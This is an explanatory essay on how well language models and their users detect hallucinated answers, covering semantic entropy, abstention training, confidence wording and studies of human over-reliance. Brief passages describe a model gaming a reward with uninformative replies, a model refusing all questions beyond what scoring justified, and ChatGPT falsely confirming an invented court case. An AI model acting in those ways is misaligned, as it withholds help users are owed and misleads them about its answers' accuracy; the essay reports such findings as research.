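When a model picks "Sydney" with a probability of only 0.55, the software running it has a sign that the answer is doubtful, but the user sees only "The capital of Australia is Sydney." *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes a model's intrinsic uncertainty from its linguistic uncertainty. Intrinsic uncertainty is high if the model would often give conflicting answers to the same question. Linguistic uncertainty is the doubt that the model's words express. The two can differ widely, and neither directly measures whether the answer is true.

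Researchers have used four signals to look for errors in a model's answers, and each signal misses some. The signals are token probabilities, the model's assessment of its own answer, agreement between repeated answers to the same question, and the confidence stated in the answer.

### Token probabilities

The simplest signal of whether a model is likely to be wrong is the probability it assigned to its answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested this signal in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using models with up to 52 billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so each possible answer was a single token such as "B". The largest models were well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities closely matched how often they were right, but calibration got much worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none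 of the above".

A model's confidence is harder to measure in free text because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.4, "It's Canberra" 0.3 and "The capital is Canberra" 0.25. No single wording reaches 0.5, although the model gives the right answer 95% of the time. A high probability can also mislead, since a model that has learned a common mistake may give that wrong answer a probability of 0.99.

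The training that turns a base model into a chatbot can also distort the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences looked poorly calibrated, but adjusting the temperature largely corrected this on several tests. Yona and colleagues cite later evidence that such training makes models more overconfident.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

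Kadavath and colleagues also had models check their own answers. After a model answered a question, a second prompt showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability the model assigned to "true" was its confidence score, called P(True). A model that had answered "Sydney" might give "true" a probability of only 0.3.

These scores helped separate right answers from wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic and programming tasks, and larger models did better. Showing the model several of its other answers first also helped. But models tended to overrate their own answers, and the scores were less well calibrated without worked examples in the prompt. A model that has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital will probably repeat the mistake when it checks its answer.

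In another experiment, the researchers trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they could answer a question correctly. Models trained on trivia could also predict, to some extent, which mathematics and programming questions they could answer. But their predictions were poorly calibrated on these new tasks, so a prediction of 80% could not be taken to mean an 80% chance of answering correctly.

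### Semantic entropy

Asking a model the same question several times can expose doubt that a single answer hides. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measure that ignores differences in wording. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France.
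3. Calculate how widely the answers spread over the groups.

In the simplest version, the spread is

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{M}\,\ln\frac{n_c}{M},$$

where M is the number of answers and n_c is the number in group c. The result is zero if all the answers mean the same thing. With ten answers, the maximum is ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten mean different things.

Suppose three imaginary models each answer the question about Australia's capital ten times, never in the same words twice:

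| Model | Answers grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 Canberra | 0 | right |
| B | 5 Sydney, 4 Canberra, 1 Melbourne | 0.94 | wrong |
| C | 10 Sydney | 0 | wrong |

For model B, the three groups contribute 0.5 × 0.69, 0.4 × 0.92 and 0.1 × 2.30, which add up to 0.94. A measure that counted every wording as a separate answer would give all three models the same score, 2.30. Semantic entropy gives model B a higher score than the other two, but gives model C's repeated error the same lowest possible score as model A's right answer.

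Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say it isn't suited to consistent errors that a model has learned from its training data. The method can also miss a confabulation by chance. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, all ten samples will agree on it in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of cases.

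The method can also raise false alarms. When the researchers asked for the launch date of BSkyB's digital television service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. All of them were right, but the method put the two versions in separate groups and flagged the answer as doubtful.

The main tests covered 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a measure that used token probabilities but ignored meaning. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and are now several generations old. P(True) improved with model size, so the gap may be smaller now.

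*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also found uncertainty over meanings to be the most robust of the signals it compared, but noted that measuring it takes a lot of computation because it requires repeated sampling. A service that checks every answer this way has to generate about eleven answers instead of one and then compare them.

### What imperfect discrimination costs

A service could use any of these signals to withhold its least certain answers, but it would also withhold some right ones. Yona and colleagues reviewed studies in which AUC values for factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has an AUC of 0.71. To bring its wrong answers down to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its right answers.

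If the 5% is a share of all questions, which fits Yona and colleagues' figures best, the model would answer 36 of every 100 questions correctly, down from 75. It would answer 5 incorrectly and decline 59. At an AUC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28% of its right answers. Yona and colleagues estimate that the loss becomes small only at an AUC of 0.95 or more, and they know of no method that reaches this on such questions.

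Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to separate all their errors from their right answers, because some errors leave no internal trace. Models give some wrong answers with high internal confidence, which supports the conjecture. It is hard to test, though, because failing to find a trace may only mean that researchers haven't found the right method. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this objection but doubt that models contain a usable representation of truth for every rare fact.

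Recent progress, such as GPT-6 Astra's on Artificial Analysis's test, doesn't show whether models have become better at telling when they are likely to be wrong. Astra may have improved at this, or its developers may have trained it to answer only when it is more confident, while it also learned more facts.

### Confidence in words and numbers

Users can ask a chatbot how sure it is. Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared four chatbots' estimates of their own performance with people's, as Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. The tasks included answering trivia questions, predicting football results and Academy Awards, and identifying hand-drawn sketches in a game. Both people and chatbots tended to overestimate beforehand how well they would do.

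After the task, the people adjusted their estimates. In Cash's example, someone who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically estimate 16 afterwards. The chatbots didn't adjust this way, and some became more overconfident. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.4.

The researchers collected the data over two years, during which the companies updated their chatbots, so the problem wasn't confined to one version. However, they asked the chatbots to estimate their total score on a whole task, not their confidence in a single answer. Cash still recommends asking chatbots how confident they are in important answers, because low stated confidence is a good reason to distrust an answer, although high stated confidence is weaker evidence that it is right. The agents that Rabanser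 and colleagues tested were overconfident about single airline tasks too.

Chatbots can also express confidence in phrases such as "I think" or "it's definitely". Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied these phrases in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They gave three models the same 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in each language. Because models seldom use such phrases unprompted, each prompt contained ten examples, half confident and half uncertain. Native or advanced speakers then rated how much certainty GPT-4o's phrases conveyed, and classifiers trained on those ratings rated the other two models' phrases.

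Across the languages, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. Strong wording was a weak sign of accuracy for GPT-4o. In English, 11% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with about 19% of all its answers. For the two Llama models, accuracy was roughly the same whatever the wording, and the smaller one got 49% of its strongly worded answers wrong.

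The models expressed confidence in the way that is usual in each language. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's confidence phrases were weak ones, such as "I think". In Mandarin, 80% were strong, compared with 42% in English. A hedge in Japanese may therefore reflect ordinary usage more than doubt about the answer.

Japanese readers seem to allow for the extra hedges in Japanese answers. Bilingual participants saw the start of an answer to a hard geography question and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. They also relied on 79% of strongly worded answers in Japanese, while the average for English was 66%. The extra hedges therefore protected Japanese readers less than their number suggests. The models are from 2024, so the error rates are out of date, but translating a warning word for word can still change its effect.

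### Matching the words to the internal signal

Developers could try to make a model's wording reflect its intrinsic uncertainty, which Yona and colleagues call faithful uncertainty. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers. Withholding them all would avoid about 40 errors but lose about 60 right answers. If the model instead adds "probably" to each one, the user gets all 100 answers with a warning that each might be wrong, but still has to find out which ones are wrong.

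They argue that this goal is achievable in principle because a model's words only have to match its own internal state, and developers can measure both. Under their definition, "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer again, but most readers will take it to mean the answer is probably true. Model C, which always answers "Sydney", would be perfectly faithful if it added "I am certain".

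In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) at Yale and Google trained small models to report confidence that matches their intrinsic confidence. The model writes a confidence score after each sentence, and the researchers estimate its intrinsic confidence from how much its repeated answers agree. Training rewards scores close to that estimate, along with correct answers, ordinary calibration and the right format.

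The model must also predict how well its scores match. If P is the predicted share of sentences with a close match and G is the actual share, the accuracy of the prediction is

$$Z = 1 - (P - G)^2.$$

For responses whose scores match better than average, training multiplies that part of the reward signal by 1 + Z. Z is 1 minus the squared difference between G, the share of sentences with matching scores, and the model's prediction of G. If three of four sentences have matching scores and the model predicted 0.95, then G is 0.75, Z is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and the multiplier is 1.96. In a second stage, another language model turns the scores into phrases such as "probably".

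The researchers trained the models on 2,000 questions and tested them on ten sets. A score of 1 means that stated and intrinsic confidence match perfectly:

| Model | Match score | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% |
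| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% |

After training, the small models matched their wording to their internal confidence better than GPT-5 and Gemini did, but they gave far fewer right answers. The comparison favours the small models, because Liu and colleagues trained them for this purpose and gave the larger models only special instructions. The extra prediction step raised the match score for both small models, but the Llama model's internal confidence had a worse Brier score with this step (0.26) than without it (0.20). Liu and colleagues warn that better self-assessment and faithful wording are "not substitutes for verification".

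### The choice between answering and abstaining

Some models answer a question even when their internal state contains signs that it cannot be answered. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters just before they produced their first token. They compared the scores of two tokens: the top one that could begin an answer and the top one that could begin an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know". If the answer token scores higher, the model leans towards answering.

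The reported difference for one unanswerable question was 3.25. The temperature formula implies that, at a temperature of one, the token that starts an answer was e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as the token that starts an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the difference predicted whether the model would answer or abstain.

On average, the difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.81, but 27% of the unanswerable questions still had a positive difference. By switching components of the models on and off, the researchers traced the choice to answer or abstain to a median of about 5% of them. Components in earlier layers pushed towards answering, while those in later layers pushed towards abstaining, though the later ones were often too weak to change the outcome.

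The researchers then trained a small separate program to read these components and make the choice. It chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did and withheld answers to answerable questions less than half as often. The models therefore already contained the information needed for a better choice.

This result doesn't refute Yona and colleagues' conjecture, because Nguyen and colleagues studied questions that nobody could answer from the information available, for example when a passage was missing. A question about an obscure person's birthday, however, has an answer, and a model may give the wrong date without any internal sign that it is wrong.

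### Training a model to abstain

Ordinary grading encourages guessing, but developers can change the reward. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B one point for a response if a second model found no conflict between the response and documents from the web, and zero otherwise. "I don't know" doesn't conflict with any document, so it also earned a point.

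A model could earn every point by always abstaining, so the training penalises it for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. This makes it easier for the model to keep the answers that already earn points and replace the others. When the penalty was too weak, the model learned to give very short, uninformative responses.

The researchers tested the model on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The table combines their published figures with shares calculated from them:

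| Test | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA, after training | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, before training | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, after training | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

On PopQA, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The model avoided about 18 wrong answers for each right answer it lost, compared with fewer than five on GPQA. When the researchers told both versions to answer every question, their accuracy hardly differed, so the training hadn't erased what the model had learned.

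The same training made long answers more selective. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining to see how the price changes. Their models answered medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer cost one, and an abstention earned r points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, it earns p − (1 − p) on average, so answering pays better than abstaining only if

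$$p > \frac{1 + r}{2}.$$

The results below show the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Qwen-3-4B | Granite-3.3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 61 / 39 / 0 | 49 / 51 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60 / 33 / 7 | 46 / 46 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 56 / 27 / 16 | 15 / 6 / 78 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48 / 10 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, even a blind guess among four options would do as well on average, and neither model abstained. At a reward of 0.3, Qwen answered 10.3% of questions wrong, down from 32.5% before training, when it could not abstain. But its right answers fell from 67.5% to 48.0%, so it lost almost one right answer for every wrong one it avoided.

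Granite stopped answering altogether when the reward for abstaining was 0.3, which went further than the scoring justified. At a reward of zero, it had answered about a fifth of the questions and got roughly 70% of those right. Answering those questions would still have scored slightly more than abstaining at 0.3. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little, but Granite's drop to no answers is too large to be due to chance.

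Rewards alone can also fail to teach a model to say "I don't know". On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never gave that answer during training, so there was almost nothing to reward. When Jha and colleagues first trained it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", before using the reward, wrong answers fell from about 50% to 26%, but right answers also fell, from about 50% to 35%.

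### Error messages and expressions of doubt

A flight booking form rejects 31 February because the date breaks a rule that a programmer wrote, and anyone who maintains the form can look up that rule. The rule may be wrong, as one was in CrowdStrike's checking program, but the form applies it to every date in the same way.

A language model's "I don't know" depends on learned estimates rather than on a rule like the one that triggers an error message, so the model can decline questions it would have got right and answer others wrongly. After Chen and colleagues' training, Qwen3-8B would have answered correctly in roughly one in twenty of the cases where it abstained on PopQA. About 60% of the answers it did give were wrong. A user who treated the absence of "I don't know" like the absence of an error message would have accepted all of those wrong answers.

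A developer can write ordinary code that warns users whenever the semantic entropy of ten answers is above 0.5. The code would always give the same result for the same ten answers. It would warn users about model B's answer, but never about model C's "Sydney".

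## How well do people tell a model's wrong answers from its right ones?

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April to summarise a paper about using poetry to discuss environmental change. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth knew this was false because he had written the paper with a colleague. They had run poetry workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol and analysed the poems. They hadn't studied memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper. The summary also gave the wrong year of publication.

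If someone else had written the paper, Illingworth could not have told from the summary alone that it was wrong. He notes that a precise number like 27% makes a sentence feel checked. Models have improved since then, and he now hardly ever gets references to works that don't exist. The errors he sees today are mostly overclaims, in which the source is real but the summary goes further, for example by turning a correlation into a cause. These are harder to catch because a reader who looks up the source will find that it exists. Illingworth cites a 2025 study of 4,900 summaries by ten models, in which most of the models generalised more broadly than the original scientific texts. In one part of the study, summaries from three of the models were nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations as experts' summaries of the same 100 medical articles.

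Most people who ask a model a question don't know the subject as well as someone who has written about it. Experiments have tested how well such people can recognise a model's errors.

### Doubting, checking and relying

People who doubt an answer may not check it, or may check it and still miss the mistake. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes skepticism, verification and reliance, which studies often conflate. Skepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification means comparing the answer with another source, though the attempt may fail. Reliance means that the answer affects what the person decides.

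Suppose an airline's chatbot gives a passenger the wrong deadline for a refund. She may doubt the answer, check the airline's website, misread the rules there and still miss the deadline. Another passenger may ignore the chatbot because he distrusts all chatbots. He avoids the error without detecting it, since he would have ignored the right deadline too.

All 18 studies listed in a review by Blanchard and colleagues examined reliance, six examined verification and only two examined skepticism. The evidence therefore mostly shows whether people used a wrong answer. It rarely shows whether they missed the error or noticed something odd and did nothing about it.

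Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and keystrokes of 77 participants who used a chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers. Participants who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted. Those who let more through tended to copy whole sections and keep going back to the chatbot. Some of them hesitated over a false statement, asked the same chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted the statement anyway. These patterns are correlations, so copying whole sections may be a sign of haste rather than a cause of missed errors.

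Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, reported checking answers more rigorously for academic or professional work, and little or not at all in everyday use. When they couldn't consult another source, several relied on intuition or common sense to judge whether an answer was plausible.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people judge whether a model's answers are right. They showed each of 301 native English speakers in the United States 40 questions with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers asked participants not to look up the trivia answers.

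In the first experiment, 122 of the participants saw the explanations that the models normally gave. The researchers also computed each model's own confidence from its token probabilities, which participants never saw. This let them compare how well the model and the participants ranked the same kinds of answers:

| Model and type of question | AUC, model's confidence | AUC, participants' estimates |
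|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

A typical participant would rate a right answer above a wrong one only about 59 or 60 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also thought the models were right much more often than they were.

Most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the exam subjects, so they had little besides the explanation to judge an answer by. The results therefore apply to the readers most likely to mistake a plausible error for a right answer, and experts would probably have done better. The questions were also harder for the models than usual, because the researchers chose them to cover all levels of model confidence. The models got only between 50% and 63% of them right.

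In the second experiment, the researchers varied the confidence and length of the explanations they showed the other 179 participants. The wording expressed low, medium or high confidence, and the text was long, short or just a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, while the bare statements had about nine.

Adding a hundred words of reasoning made participants more confident in the answer but no better at telling right from wrong. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the statistical test favoured the conclusion that length made no difference to AUC.

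Both values are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers assigned the confident and unsure wording without regard to the model's actual confidence. As a result, some of the doubts the model expressed were false. One question was what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 chose the right answer, velocity. When the researchers instructed it to sound unsure, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together.

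Participants gave clearly lower estimates after "I am not sure" than after "I am somewhat sure", and higher ones after "I am sure". To simulate a model whose wording reflects its confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the estimates for which the two happened to match, such as unsure wording with low confidence. In this subset, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models, and their estimates came closer to the models' real accuracy.

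Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. After rating the model's answer, they chose an answer themselves, and in 82% of cases they agreed with the model. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps little if the reader has no better answer and no way to find one. Matching the wording to the model's confidence also can't reveal errors that the model makes with high confidence.

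GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o are now several generations old. Current models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to notice, so people would not necessarily do better today.

### General and specific warnings

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. This might make people's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy more realistic on average, but if it lowers their confidence in every answer equally, it can't help them decide which answer to check.

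The experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed are broadly consistent with this. In one, showing some medical students the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes made no significant difference to how they used its diagnostic advice. Another made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false statements.

More specific information worked better. In three kinds of task, people were better at detecting a system's errors when they were told where it tended to fail. For example, someone who knows that a model often miscounts letters can distrust its letter counts and still accept its translations. Source citations and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers. Explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, which fits what Steyvers and colleagues found about the length of explanations.

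Blanchard and colleagues note that the studies that used medical questions used no other kind, so none of them shows whether the subject made people more careful. These studies therefore can't confirm the common assumption that users read more critically when an answer concerns medicine, money or the law.

### Style, friendliness and unclear corrections

Style can make up for mistakes in users' ratings. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, a page of research news, users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct information. They may have noticed the errors and marked the eloquent system down for them, but up for its style. Even so, a company that compared the two systems by user ratings alone would see no difference. Satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy in other tasks too. Blanchard and colleagues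 describe an experiment on choosing a car in which people found a search tool based on a language model more satisfying than conventional search, even when it led them to less accurate decisions. A conversational manner seems to have a similar effect, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

When a model corrects a user's mistake, the user has to notice the correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how clearly seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. In some prompts, the researchers asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms or resources related to the statement, or a professor asked for academic papers about it, without asking whether it was true.

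The models questioned or corrected the false statement in 65.3% of their answers to the student and the professor. About 45% of those answers (29.4% of the total) also contained praise or agreement, usually before the correction. Many corrections were indirect, such as writing that a statement "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" instead of calling it false. The models were less likely to correct a statement if the user attributed it to a textbook rather than to a friend.

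Another language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, sorted the phrases into these categories, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of native speakers. The researchers then tested how 300 people understood the answers. Readers could take an answer as neutral or as supporting the false statement even when it contained a correction. A correction doesn't help someone who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital if they miss it.

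### Following planted errors

In everyday use, people decide for themselves whether to consult a chatbot and what to do with its answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied these decisions in preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Participants answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents. Many people first think it is 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10.

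Participants with access to the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, could use it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others. Each answer came with a short explanation. The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory, about a third of whom worked without the chatbot:

| Condition | Share of right answers |
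|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and incorrect advice 79.8% of the time.

Participants followed the chatbot's wrong advice four times out of five, but this rate overstates its influence because some of them would have given the same answer anyway. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people tend to come up with on their own, and participants without the chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, although that average includes questions on which people didn't consult the chatbot.

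Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Participants with access rated their confidence in their answers at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

In a second experiment, with 485 participants, Shaw and Nave gave some people only 30 seconds per question. Among people without the chatbot, the time limit cut the share of right answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice answered 71.3% of questions correctly when the chatbot was right, which is more than people without it got right when they had more time. When the chatbot was wrong, they answered only 12.1% correctly.

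The third experiment tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer. They also learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. The table shows how often people who consulted the chatbot rejected its advice. The last column is calculated from the other two by treating a rejection as low confidence and an acceptance as high confidence:

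| Group | Rejected right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 7.3% | 20.2% | 0.56 |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 12.4% | 20.0% | 0.54 |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 7.8% | 42.3% | 0.67 |

Rewards and feedback made people more selective. They rejected wrong advice twice as often and right advice somewhat less often. But they still followed wrong advice more than half of the time. Because rewards and feedback came together, the experiment can't show which of them helped. People outside a laboratory rarely learn straight away whether an answer was right. (What they learn from a model over many uses is a separate question.)

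In the first experiment, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each answer. On average, they were about equally confident whether the chatbot's advice had been right or wrong, though answers with higher ratings were more likely to be right.

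Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender". Across their three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time. They rejected its answer and found the right one 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the question wrong 7% of the time. Shaw and Nave count every case of following a wrong answer as surrender, but some people may have thought about the question first. For example, someone might wrongly work out that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents, then get the same answer from the chatbot and take it as confirmation.

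### When following the model makes sense

In the first of these experiments, having the chatbot helped on balance. Participants who had it answered 71.0% of questions correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which averages to about 51% if it was right half the time. Participants without it answered 45.8% correctly. If people had used a chatbot that was right 90% of the time in the same way, they would have answered about 67% correctly. Participants didn't know that the researchers had tampered with the chatbot, and their experience with ordinary chatbots may have given them good reason to trust it. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a system with a better record may be the best choice.

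Suppose a model is right on 90% of questions and a user would be right on 60% without it. If the user always follows the model, 90% of the answers will be right. Now suppose the user can spot every error and replaces each wrong answer with their own. If the two make errors independently, the user will be right on 60% of the questions that the model gets wrong, for a total of

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.96.$$

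So even a user who detected every error would raise accuracy by at most six percentage points. The gain would be smaller if the model's errors were mostly on questions that the user also finds hard. If the user could answer only 20% of the questions the model got wrong, the combined accuracy would be 92%.

Real users also reject some right answers. Let d be the share of wrong answers that a user rejects and f the share of right answers that the user rejects. If the user's replacement answers are right 60% of the time, the share of right answers is

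$$0.9(1-f) + 0.6(0.9f + 0.1d) = 0.9 - 0.36f + 0.06d.$$

Rejecting some of the model's answers is better than always following it only if the user rejects wrong answers at more than six times the rate of right ones. A user who rejects 40% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones has an AUC of 0.60, about the same as participants in the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. This user would get 85.2% of answers right, almost five points less than by always following the model. Rejecting answers at the rates Shaw and Nave found with rewards and feedback would give 89.7%, still slightly worse than always following the model. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who changed a model's answer were also right less often than the model.

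Deferring to the model makes sense only if the user knows that it is better than they are at that kind of question. Illingworth, for example, was a better judge of his own paper than Claude was. A model that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only half the time on some subjects, and the user may not know which ones. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, although a wrong dose of medicine matters more than a wrong film title.

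Doubts are more useful as a reason to check an answer than as a reason to replace it with a guess. Suppose the same user, who doubts 40% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, looks up every doubtful answer in a reference work that is always correct. The share of right answers then rises to 94%, and the doubts about right answers cost only time. (How much time depends on the check.)

Users can spot a model's errors better by answering the question themselves first than by relying on the model's wording. If a model is right 90% of the time, a user is right 60% of the time, and they err independently and never make the same mistake, they will agree only when both are right, which is on 54% of questions. All the model's errors will be among the other 46%. Using disagreement as a warning gives an AUC of 0.80, slightly higher than the models' own confidence achieved in the study by Steyvers and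 colleagues. But the model is right in 78% of the disagreements and the user in only 13%, so a user who disagrees should check the answer rather than assume the model is wrong. The method fails when people and models are prone to the same mistakes, as in the experiments with tempting wrong answers. It also requires users to do work that many of them wanted the model to do.

### Errors are rarer outside the laboratory

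Participants in experiments see a far higher share of wrong answers than most users normally do. The chatbot was wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiments, and the models were wrong between 37% and 50% of the time in those by Steyvers and colleagues. Researchers include this many errors because, if only one answer in a hundred were wrong, a participant who saw 40 answers would probably never see an error.

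The share of errors affects how often a doubt is justified. Take again the user who doubts 40% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Doubts per 1,000 answers | Justified doubts | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 200 | 67% |
| 10% | 220 | 40 | 18% |
| 5% | 210 | 20 | 10% |
| 1% | 202 | 4 | 2% |

The user tells right answers from wrong ones equally well in every row. But when only 5% of answers are wrong, the model turns out to be right in nine out of ten checks, and the user may well conclude that checking is a waste of time. Illingworth similarly observes from his own experience that people stop looking for mistakes as mistakes become rarer.

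The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often people are misled in daily life. They exaggerate how many wrong answers people meet. They may also exaggerate how alert people are, because participants know that somebody is studying their answers. In one study, Steyvers and colleagues asked participants in every question how likely the model was to be right, which people using a chatbot to plan a trip may never ask themselves.

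### Lawyers, passengers and patients

Professionals have submitted invented references even when a mistake could damage their careers. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Like some participants in the study by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, he had checked the answer with the system that produced it. He asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. In June 2023 the judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

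Courts in several countries have since penalised lawyers for similar filings. Blanchard and colleagues report that the courts treated these as failures by lawyers to verify their work rather than as excusable errors by a tool. The 1,598 US cases that Voss reported by June 2026 are only the ones that somebody detected. A lawyer can't recognise an invented case by its name, but a search of a legal database will usually show that it doesn't exist. Opposing lawyers and judges routinely do such searches, which helps explain why so many invented cases have come to light. A search is less likely to expose an overstated claim about a real decision, because the case exists and somebody has to read it to find the error.

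Customers may have less of a duty to check a chatbot's answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, and he relied on that answer. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity and that the correct rules were available elsewhere on its website. A Canadian tribunal rejected this defence in 2024 and held the airline responsible for the misleading information.

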